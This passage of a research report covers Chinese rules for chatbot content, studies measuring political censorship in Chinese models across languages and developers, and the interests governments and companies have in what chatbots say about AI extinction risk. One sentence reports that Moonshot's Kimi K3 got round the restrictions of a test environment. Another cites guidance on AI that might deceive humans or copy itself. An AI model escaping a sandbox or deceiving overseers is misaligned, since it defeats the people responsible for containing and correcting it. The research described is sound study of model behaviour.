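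Comparing answers from the same model largely avoids this limit, because the company's peculiarities affect both sides of the comparison. Researchers could take one open-weight model and vary the language, the stage of training or the host, turning web search on only to measure its effect.

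## Does Chinese law tell chatbots what to say about AI risk?

Chinese law sets many limits on what a public chatbot may say, but the main rules don't mention AI catastrophe. A chatbot in China can describe human extinction without obviously breaking any of them, though criticizing how the Chinese government handles AI could break them. The rules may also affect answers about extinction indirectly, through the text that developers train on.

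### The Interim Measures

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other departments issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, undermines social stability or spreads false and harmful information, among other things. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

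Companies must also register a chatbot with the regulator if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most general-purpose chatbots. To register, they submit a report assessing the service, which they can write themselves or hire someone else to write. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out the first detailed test for these reports. In-house reports had to be signed by the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality, so those people had reason to worry about a bad answer.

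### How a company tests its chatbot

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its English translation is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its stated purposes include supporting registration. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the translation in May 2026, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

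The standard lists 31 content risks. "Illegal and unhealthy" information, an official term, mainly means anything that contains one of the first 29. The company builds its own keyword list and question banks, within these limits:

| Part of the test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal and unhealthy |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items checked by hand, 10% of the total by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
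| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None |
| Questions that might produce risky content | 2,000, updated monthly | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% refused, in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500, updated monthly | At most 5% refused, in a sample of 300 |

The last bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything sensitive. The model has to answer ordinary questions about the political system without harming the national image. This rewards soft censorship, in which a model answers but leaves out or recasts the awkward parts.

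AI, by contrast, is not a required subject in any of the banks. The required categories account for 1,130 of the 2,000 content questions and 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords. Companies choose the rest and can include AI, but outsiders can't tell from the standard whether DeepSeek or Moonshot tests its models on extinction.

Even if a company did test its chatbot's answers about AI risk, the pass mark would have little effect on them. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 content questions were about AI risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. Failing all ten would lower the score by one percentage point, and the company could still pass. The Interim Measures contain no allowance for failed answers, however, and one notorious answer could get the company into trouble despite a good average.

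### Could an answer about extinction break the rules?

The table covers the 31 risks, grouping similar ones together. The second and third columns are inferences from the wording, not official rulings.

| Content risk | Would a plain answer about extinction or loss of control fall under it? | What might |
|---|---|---|
| Subverting state power or the socialist system | No | Calling for the end of Party rule because the Party can't be trusted with AI |
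| Harming national security, interests or image | Not by itself | Saying that China's military AI could start a nuclear war |
| Separatism, or undermining unity and social stability | Unlikely | Urging people to blockade data centres |
| Terrorism or extremism | No | Praising a group that wants AI to exterminate humanity |
| Ethnic hatred | No | Blaming an ethnic group for the danger |
| Violence, obscenity or pornography | No | Encouraging attacks on AI researchers |
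| False and harmful information | Possibly, if it presents a guess as fact | Inventing a report that a model has escaped from a Chinese laboratory |
| Other content that the law prohibits | Not in general | Revealing state secrets about an AI accident |
| Discrimination (nine risks) | No | Claiming that people of one nationality can't be trusted with AI |
| Commercial violations (five risks) | No | Disclosing a developer's trade secrets |
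| Violating other people's rights (seven risks) | Rarely, for instance if it harmed a frightened user's mental health | Falsely accusing a named executive of hiding a dangerous model |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in high-stakes services (two risks) | Only in services such as counselling or medicine | A counselling chatbot telling a patient that extinction is certain |

"False and harmful information" comes closest to covering claims about extinction. But the claim that AI might wipe out humanity is a forecast, and nobody can show that it is false. A chatbot that puts the chance at 10% is repeating the kind of number that Party media have printed. Telling users that a runaway AI will kill them next week would be much riskier for the company, because officials could treat it as a rumour that causes panic.

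A separate clause asks all providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". In principle, a regulator could use it against a chatbot that calls extinction nearly certain. But it would be a weak basis for punishing an ordinary warning, since prominent Chinese scientists and the Party's theory journal have written about threats to human survival. Assessors also check only whether the company has technical measures for accuracy, and the clause sets no pass rate.

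The rules on refusal also favour an answer. Models must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. The question "Could AI cause human extinction?" doesn't invite illegal content. A crude keyword filter might still block a question about AI risk by accident, for instance if the user asked whether AI could "overthrow" governments and the company had put that word on its list.

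Answers become riskier for a company as they move from the technology to the people in charge of it. A chatbot could say that competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and probably that Chinese developers do it too. If it added that Chinese regulators were covering up the danger, a regulator could easily object under the clause on national image. Answers about military AI raise the same problem and also touch on national security. An answer that called the Party's leadership of technology the main threat to humanity would be the riskiest, because a regulator could read it as an attack on the political system. In Opper's June poll, one of Xiaomi's models warned about oppressive regimes. The company would find that warning much harder to defend if it had named China.

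It is less clear whether the rules cover a proposal for China to pause AI development. Such a proposal contradicts policy, but disagreeing with a policy is not one of the 31 risks. A cautious company might still avoid the subject, because "national interest" has no clear limits and the company faces the consequences if it guesses wrong.

### Two sentences that disappeared

Two sentences in the 2024 document come closer to the subject. In one, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The instruction covered which systems to worry about, not what a chatbot should tell its users, and no test accompanied it.

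The other sentence required providers to check what users typed in every conversation, to guide the model towards "positive" content (积极正向). A company could have taken that as a reason to make answers about extinction more reassuring. Neither sentence is in the 2025 standard. The drafters may have dropped the first because the AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out between the two documents, covers such risks at length.

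The split between the two documents fits an older division in Chinese policy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that the Cyberspace Administration's first "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms aimed to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. When the Party leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, it listed this alongside disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in another section. Officials can therefore worry about catastrophe without connecting it to their censorship of chatbots.

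The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. Like the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, it deals with how AI systems behave and doesn't prescribe what a chatbot should say about AI risk.

### Training text from the state

The government can also influence answers by screening and supplying the text that models learn from. Under the standard, a "source" can be a whole website, so if more than 5% of a foreign newspaper's articles fail the political test, a developer should leave out the entire site, including its reporting on AI safety. That test can be broad. The draft companion standard on training data, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, treats censoring text that criticises Party rule or presents China unflatteringly as part of safety.

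Developers who use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio. The screening hasn't removed the ideas of alignment research, since Chinese models use them to explain AI risk when asked in English.

The state first contributed training text of its own with the Chinese Basic AI Corpus, which a committee of the Cybersecurity Association of China released on 20 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. The corpus held 50 billion tokens. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* compares this with the roughly 410 billion tokens of filtered web text that OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3.

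The latest edition, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, came out on 15 September 2026. According to a *People's Daily* report, carried by 网易 as *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), it contains 120 gigabytes of "trusted" data, which the association and the national computer emergency centre prepared under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance.

The corpus is small by current standards. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so 120 gigabytes of uncompressed text is about 40 billion characters. DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if every character counted as a token, the corpus would make up less than 0.3% of a training set that size.

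A small share can still matter if developers repeat the text many times or use it late in training. Waight and colleagues changed Llama 2's answers about Chinese politics with only 6,400 scripted articles. But the standard doesn't require companies to use the state corpus, and *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* notes that commercial developers don't disclose their training text. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the corpus went into Qwen or Kimi.

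State media are pursuing the same aim. People's Daily Online reported in June 2026 on a meeting of an alliance for a "mainstream values corpus" (主流价值语料). On 3 December, it launched "People's Source" (人民信源), a service meant to make authoritative information machine-readable and get models to accept it. If chatbots search such a service when they answer, it could affect their answers immediately, without retraining.

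Users may not notice. Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, told The New York Times (*China wants to shape what the world's AI knows*) that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". A reader who distrusts the *People's Daily* might believe the same sentence from a chatbot.

But training a model on more official text wouldn't necessarily make it dismiss the risk of extinction. The *People's Daily*, for example, has printed Zeng Yi's discussion of superintelligence and Xue Lan's warning about loss of control. A model that learned from those articles might pick up both official phrases and a serious view of the danger.

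### Whom the rules reach

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and development, and AI that companies use only internally. The rules cover DeepSeek's Chinese app, but not an American company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them in Virginia.

The rules can still affect how a model behaves wherever its weights are used. The standard asks developers to filter training data and to use safety examples in fine-tuning, and both change the model itself. It also defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter in the app shouldn't be enough to pass the content test. A developer could train a separate version for release abroad, but that costs money, and the developer has no legal reason to do it.

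In China, the rules also apply to models that run on phones. The Standardization Administration of China asks providers of these services to install a module that checks the model's output against keyword lists and updates the lists when the phone goes online.

US federal policy on chatbot answers is much narrower and works through government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, meaning that its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies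 how to put these principles into contracts. The order doesn't govern the chatbots that companies offer to the public, though a company may well use one model for both markets. The order doesn't mention extinction, but under the first principle a federal employee who asked about it should be told how widely experts disagree. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological "dogma" but doesn't define "dogma", so an official who considered extinction warnings ideological could try to apply the order to them.

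## On which subjects do Chinese models follow the state's line?

Chinese models follow the state's line most closely on Taiwan, the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, Party leaders and organised protest. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2023, and their figures range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The results depend on the subject, the language of the question, the developer, how the researchers accessed the model and, often, what they counted as censorship. None of these tests measured answers about human extinction.

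### Refusals and omissions

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish two kinds of censorship. One is hard censorship, in which a model refuses to answer or gives an off-topic or stock reply. When they asked DeepSeek about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017, it replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

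In soft censorship, a model answers but leaves out or plays down something important. Pan and Xu give an example in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked a Chinese model about internet censorship in China, and it replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" to create a "clean space". It never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, so someone who had never heard of the Firewall couldn't tell that anything was missing.

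Soft censorship, in which a model answers but leaves things out, is harder to measure than refusal because researchers must first decide what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues collected 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures, written by 14 models in six languages, and counted an omission whenever a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models included. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China than when asked about other people. Baidu's model seldom refused, but it left out more.

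The finding about Baidu is shaky. The models agreed on an accusation or a credit concerning serious crimes for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures. Most of the models were Western, so the "full answer" was largely a Western one. Baidu's model also wrote shorter answers, which leave out more information of every kind.

### The subjects that set it off

Pan and Xu drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media, and put them to nine models, usually 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% (ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model) to 60% (BaiChuan), and DeepSeek's was about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable or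 more prone to refuse in general. Pan and Xu suspect that regulation explains the difference, but say their study can't prove it.

Two large tests of DeepSeek's R1 seem to contradict each other, although both took their topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. *R1dacted* kept only prompts that R1 censored and that none of three American models flagged as unsafe, which left 10,030 prompts in English. The researchers then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects. On the least censored subject, the Great Leap Forward, it censored 67%.

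*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, which asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, found far less suppression. R1 returned an error or a blank on 12 topics, about 2%. On another 72, about 11%, its written reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

Much of this difference probably comes from the studies' definitions. In *R1dacted*, 97% of the censored answers were stock replies praising China, which R1 gave without writing any reasoning first, and 3% were refusals. A stock reply about Taiwan mentions Taiwan, so it would have passed the keyword test in the other study.

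The keyword study also compared R1's answers with answers that DeepSeek's V3 wrote from the same reasoning. R1's answers were less likely to mention "government" or "transparency" and more likely to mention "innovation", a word the *People's Daily* uses often. But they also left out neutral words such as "dimension" and "core", so some of the difference may just be style.

R1's reasoning is sometimes no franker than its answers. When *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested R1 on Taiwan's sovereignty, the model's reasoning included the official position. R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English.

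Both the keyword study and CEIAS found that the effect depends heavily on the subject. In the keyword study, R1 suppressed most on courts and law enforcement, politics and ideology, and history, and showed no detectable censorship on technology and science or on the environment. CEIAS put the same 40 questions about each of 37 places to four Chinese models. A little under 10% of the English answers drifted substantially from the place in question towards China, often in official language. Questions about human rights, political opposition and surveillance could trigger this drift, whether they were about Estonia or Kenya. Questions about the international order and United Nations reform could too. Questions about food, geography, education and most economic and technological subjects got clear answers. The exception was Taiwan, where even a question about food could produce a statement that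 the island belongs to China.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of naming China. They wrote lawful, non-violent political requests and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese models refused these requests in English.

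| Model | Request set in China | Same request set abroad |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% |

They also found that the Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. The models were more likely to refuse to help with a campaign than with a statement of opinion, even if the campaign supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors had the same priority. They left a lot of criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some requests that only expressed criticism.

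The same researchers have weaker evidence that Chinese models are stricter than American ones about politics in particular. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But that difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models.

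### The language of the question

In most of the tests, Chinese models follow the official line more closely in Chinese than in English. The table combines CEIAS's results for its ten most sensitive topics with an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking by the US government's CAISI. The two measure different things, so results can be compared only within a row.

| What the researchers measured | Model | English | Chinese |
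|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that substantially insert China or Party messaging (CEIAS) | Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| | GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Party talking points that the answers agree with (CAISI) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | 26% |

Testing GLM-5 only in English would have given the misleading impression that it rarely repeats Party messages. Similarly, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, accurately answered all of the paper's 32 sensitive questions in English, including ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

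Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese, but the developer's country mattered more than the language. *R1dacted* can't show whether R1 is stricter in Chinese or English, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had already censored in English. R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

Unlike the other studies, Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that chatbots' answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. In 2025 the press-freedom group put over 100 prompts on about 30 topics to the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots, using accounts set to New York. It published no rates, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Its result may also differ because it tested the companies' own chatbots, whose filters can block a subject in any language, while CEIAS reached the models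 through OpenRouter.

The language effect that Waight and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 also appears in later American models. Osmonbekov quotes their finding that raters judged the answer in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o.

Osmonbekov also describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. In those tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. A model's refusal to criticise Xi therefore does not prove that it had Chinese training.

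### Official apps and downloaded weights

Alibaba's QwQ-32B shows the clearest contrast between an official service and the model it runs. In *R1dacted*'s tests, the downloaded model clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. The same model was much stricter in Alibaba's web chat, though *R1dacted* gives no refusal rate for that version. The 13 also include only clear refusals, so the downloaded model could have left things out of other answers.

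Users can sometimes see a filter delete a chatbot's answer. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the chatbot began to write "Liu". The model was evidently about to name Liu Xiaobo, and something outside it removed the text.

Other restrictions are in the weights. R1 gave its stock replies even when researchers ran it themselves, which they considered the first case of its kind. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) tested products that developers had built on Chinese models. According to its report, *Guided Intelligence*, the developers struggled to remove the official "guidance of public opinion" (舆论导向). A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model can therefore pass on the Chinese government's position without intending to.

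But censorship doesn't always carry over when developers train one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. They censored at most 0.3% of the prompts in *R1dacted*, perhaps because the training examples included few censored answers.

### Differences between developers

No developer is consistently the strictest. Qwen has looked like both the mildest and the harshest of the Chinese models:

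- QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 of 10,030 prompts.
- Qwen 3.5 gave Party messaging in about 14% of answers on CEIAS's most sensitive topics, in either language.
- A Qwen model gave propaganda in 94% of its answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese, according to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*.
- Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 on Taiwan's sovereignty, in Chinese and in English.

The tests covered different models and asked different questions. CEIAS asked mainly about other countries, and Qwen tended to stay on the subject. The other tests concentrated on China. GLM shows the reverse pattern. In *Detection Is Cheap* it produced no propaganda in Chinese, answering 88% of the questions accurately and refusing the other 12%, but GLM-5 frequently inserted official messages about China when CEIAS asked in Mandarin about other countries.

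Companies also seem to use different methods. Reporters Without Borders found that DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer and sometimes completely misleading answers. Pan and Xu also saw models invent facts, including one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer hides the truth as effectively as a refusal, though it might be an ordinary error by a model with little information.

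In September 2025 CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Party narratives as four American models. CAISI is not a neutral source, since the US government had told it to look for such narratives and it also celebrated American dominance in AI in the announcement. But independent tests broadly support its finding. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing results like these. In August 2026 a Democratic congressman asked the commerce secretary whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship (Khanna 2026).

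### Does it carry over to AI risk?

Censorship might extend to AI governance, because developers already know how to make a model avoid a subject, and a little training on one subject can affect others. *R1dacted* trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other sensitive subjects. A developer might change a model's answers about AI governance in this way without deciding to.

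The government also has a published position on AI that models can repeat. CEIAS found that questions about the international order and UN reform can trigger official language, and Chinese texts on AI governance discuss both. A model may therefore treat a question about how countries should cooperate to prevent an AI catastrophe as one about foreign policy.

But an official position isn't enough to make Chinese models follow the state's line. The Chinese government has firm views on the economy and education, and CEIAS still got clear answers about them. The models reliably follow the line on subjects that threaten the Party's legitimacy, its territorial claims or its control over organised groups. The claim that a superintelligence might kill everyone doesn't obviously threaten any of these.

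*Information Suppression* provides the best direct evidence against a carry-over, because its researchers questioned R1 in Chinese. All 22 of its technology and science topics came from articles that censors had deleted, yet R1 showed no detectable censorship on any of them. If R1 had censored these topics at its overall rate of 13%, the chance of finding none in 22 would have been about 5%. R1 also responded normally on "Artificial Intelligence", one of the 20 harmless topics used for comparison.

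However, the test could only detect blank replies and answers that dropped the topic's keywords. If R1 had said that AI was safe and controllable under the Party's leadership, the test would have counted the answer as uncensored. The result makes hard censorship of AI unlikely but provides little evidence about soft censorship.

Kauk's survey makes a general ban on discussing extinction very unlikely, but it only covers answers in English. The models might still follow the state's line in Chinese, as GLM-5 does on other subjects that it discusses frankly in English. Kauk also asked about humanity as a whole, and the answers might differ if the questions mentioned China or its government.

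### Where an effect is most likely

Political censorship probably affects questions about AI risk most when they also touch on a subject that is already censored. The table ranks some examples from least to most likely to trigger censorship. The last column gives predictions based on the tests above, since nobody seems to have measured how the models answer these questions.

| Question | Closest subject in the tests | Likely effect in Chinese |
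|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause human extinction? | Technology and science | Little or none |
| Who should govern dangerous AI internationally? | International order, UN reform | Official phrases and proposals |
| Should China pause AI development? | Chinese government policy | An answer that defends current policy |
| Could AI surveillance keep a government in power forever? | Surveillance, human rights | A general answer that leaves out China |
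| Is the government hiding an AI accident at a Chinese company? | Public scandals | Reassurance about the official response |
| Could the Party lose control of its own AI systems? | Party leadership and legitimacy | A stock reply or a refusal |
| Can you help me organise a petition in Beijing to stop superintelligence? | Collective action | Refusal |

If asked whether China should pause AI development, a Chinese chatbot would probably say no, but so might an American one, as Opper's poll about a pause showed. State influence would therefore be easier to see in the chatbot's reasons than in its answer. It might say that a pause would give up safety benefits or hand the lead to less careful developers, which are common arguments everywhere. If it said that China already balances development and security and that the Party's policy is correct, it would be defending the government.

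Food safety, normally a permitted topic, became sensitive in July 2025, when hundreds of Chinese children got lead poisoning from food containing industrial pigments. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about the scandal, it answered that the government put people's lives and health first and had begun to investigate. Its answers were just as vague when it was asked for more detail, including who was responsible. A chatbot could respond in the same way to questions about an accident involving a Chinese AI system, even if it readily discussed hypothetical accidents or ones in the United States.

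Asking whether the Party could lose control of its own AI systems also raises doubts about its competence. Official texts say that AI must stay under human control, but they don't discuss how the Party itself might fail to keep it there. A model could easily draw on them for a reply that sounds relevant but avoids the question. It might, for example, list China's laws and monitoring systems without addressing whether they could fail.

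Researchers could test whether a model is reacting to the Chinese government or to AI risk by copying Liu and colleagues' design. They would ask the model whether a government could lose control of its AI, changing only whether the question names the government of China, the United States or an invented country. If the model discussed the danger frankly for the invented country but gave only reassurance about China, the trigger would be the Chinese government, not AI risk. The invented country is a better comparison than the United States because Chinese officials have also published views on American AI, and a model that had learned those views might be unusually willing to describe an American disaster.

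## Which answers would suit governments and companies in each country?

The Party has an obvious interest in what chatbots say about Tiananmen, but it is harder to tell who gains from an answer about human extinction, because governments and companies can benefit from alarm as well as reassurance. Commentators often assign a motive anyway. When a DeepSeek researcher warned in November 2025 that AI might harm society, Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively’* called such warnings from American AI billionaires "probably just hype" but said this one sounded like "the literal party line".

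A motive can explain almost any answer after the fact, so testing that explanation requires first working out which answers would serve the motive and which would not. Public statements by the two countries' governments and companies give a fair idea of what each would want a chatbot to say.

### A danger that Beijing can manage

China generally treats advanced AI as powerful but manageable, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). It is deploying the technology quickly while drafting mandatory standards, including one for the safety of AI agents. The chatbot answer that would suit the state best is that the danger is serious but a competent government can deal with it. Putting the chance of extinction at 50% would make the quick deployment look reckless, and putting it at zero would make the standards look pointless.

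Warnings about AI's dangers are also useful to China in diplomacy. At the end of September 2026 Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, told *Newsweek* that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that he also said Xi and Trump had agreed the week before on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If AI endangers everyone, Washington has a reason to talk to Beijing and a weaker case for cutting it off. This argument depends on the risks being real. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), a *Global Times* article, makes it openly, arguing that declaring a winner in the AI race would not make the shared risks disappear.

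Chinese officials may also be sincerely worried, since the Communist Party works hard to stay in control and has little to gain from AI that nobody controls. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, sees Xi's interest in maintaining order as an opening for cooperation on risk.

An answer could suit Beijing without giving a low probability of AI catastrophe, though a very high one would be unwelcome. Beijing's interests have clearer implications for the rest of the answer, which would present AI as a danger that governments can manage together while development continues, and would blame American rivalry for making matters worse. People who expect Chinese models to play down extinction are considering only the government's wish to look in control.

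### Customers, chips and open weights

At a government-organised conference in Wuzhen, DeepSeek's Chen Deli gave the warning that Gizmodo discussed. According to Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025), he expected AI to help people in the short term but threaten jobs within five to ten years. He said it might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty years, and that technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender". Chen was "extremely positive" about the technology but negative about its effect on society.

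Chen's forecast is bleak, but it isn't about extinction, and it needn't hurt sales, because customers would pay for a model that can do anyone's job. Gizmodo's argument that he was following a party line rests mostly on the setting and on the Chinese state's power over its technology companies. What he said fits that argument less well, because official texts treat disruption to society as a risk to be managed, while Chen seemed to expect it, and because the organisers had asked him about DeepSeek's success.

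Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a later and more technical warning, a DeepSeek paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy". A line in a joint paper is not Liang's personal forecast, and unreliable agents are a much smaller problem than the end of humanity. But DeepSeek wants customers to run agents on its models, so it had some reason not to publish this criticism. The admission is therefore more credible than a warning that makes the product look impressive.

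Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, took a different view on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for slower development. He suggested that Chinese developers might be unable to see the risks that American companies reported, and "may need to speed up their pace" until they could. The argument is odd because it recommends approaching a danger to find out whether it exists. It also suits Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that advanced models need, although the company already couldn't meet Chinese demand and so had little need to create more. Xu also called for a balance between development and risk, much as officials do.

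Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that an Oxford researcher agrees with Xu's premise that Chinese labs can't yet perceive these risks. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round the restrictions of a test environment the month before, which is evidence against that premise. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along with recursive self-improvement than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. A chatbot that followed Xu would call loss of control a real danger, but mainly an American one for now.

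Xu also defended open models. According to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), which draws on Huawei's record of the session, he said that most Chinese models are open source, so outsiders can follow their progress fairly well. By contrast, he said, perhaps only the American companies know how complex their own models are. On this view openness is a safety measure, although published weights don't reveal what a company is still training.

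*中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (박, 2026) describes a much angrier case for openness, which a leading DeepSeek developer made in a WeChat post on 14 September. The developer wrote that humanity has never hesitated to destroy itself, and that joining the arms race was necessary because anyone who quit or deliberately delayed a model's training would only be overtaken by other companies. The developer also argued that if a few companies controlled most of the resources, the result would probably be a dystopia in which a tiny elite had the best AI and everyone else had weak versions. The developer therefore wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post had over 100,000 views in two days. The developer then added that these were personal opinions and that criticising Anthropic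 had not been the point.

The post shows that a company that releases open weights doesn't have to deny that AI is dangerous. It has a reason to play down misuse, because it can't recall a model that terrorists have downloaded, but also a reason to emphasize the danger of a few companies keeping the best AI for themselves.

Some people in Chinese technology have argued against their apparent interest. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), Zhang Hongjiang asks developers to put more effort into testing whether models are reliable and secure than into making them more capable. Zhang is a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, so he might be expected to want fast growth.

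### Optimism from the White House

President Trump's position in the autumn of 2026 was clearer. On 13 September he likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. When reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

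On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the companies will police themselves through voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. Projecting optimism is also useful at home, where the public was already souring on AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Americans were turning against it over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before the extinction warnings reached them.

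A chatbot that suited the White House would therefore say that extinction is very unlikely, that American companies are taking care of safety, and that slowing down would help China. But alarm can also be useful in Washington, because the case for keeping the best chips away from China is stronger if advanced AI seems dangerous, and there is little reason for a safety accord if it does not. Members of Congress do not all share the White House's view. Senator Sanders, for example, has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

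The Trump administration has shown that it can hurt a developer that defies it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Although the dispute is about military and surveillance uses rather than what Claude says about extinction, it gives American developers a reason to avoid annoying the government in other ways.

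### American labs can sell fear and calm

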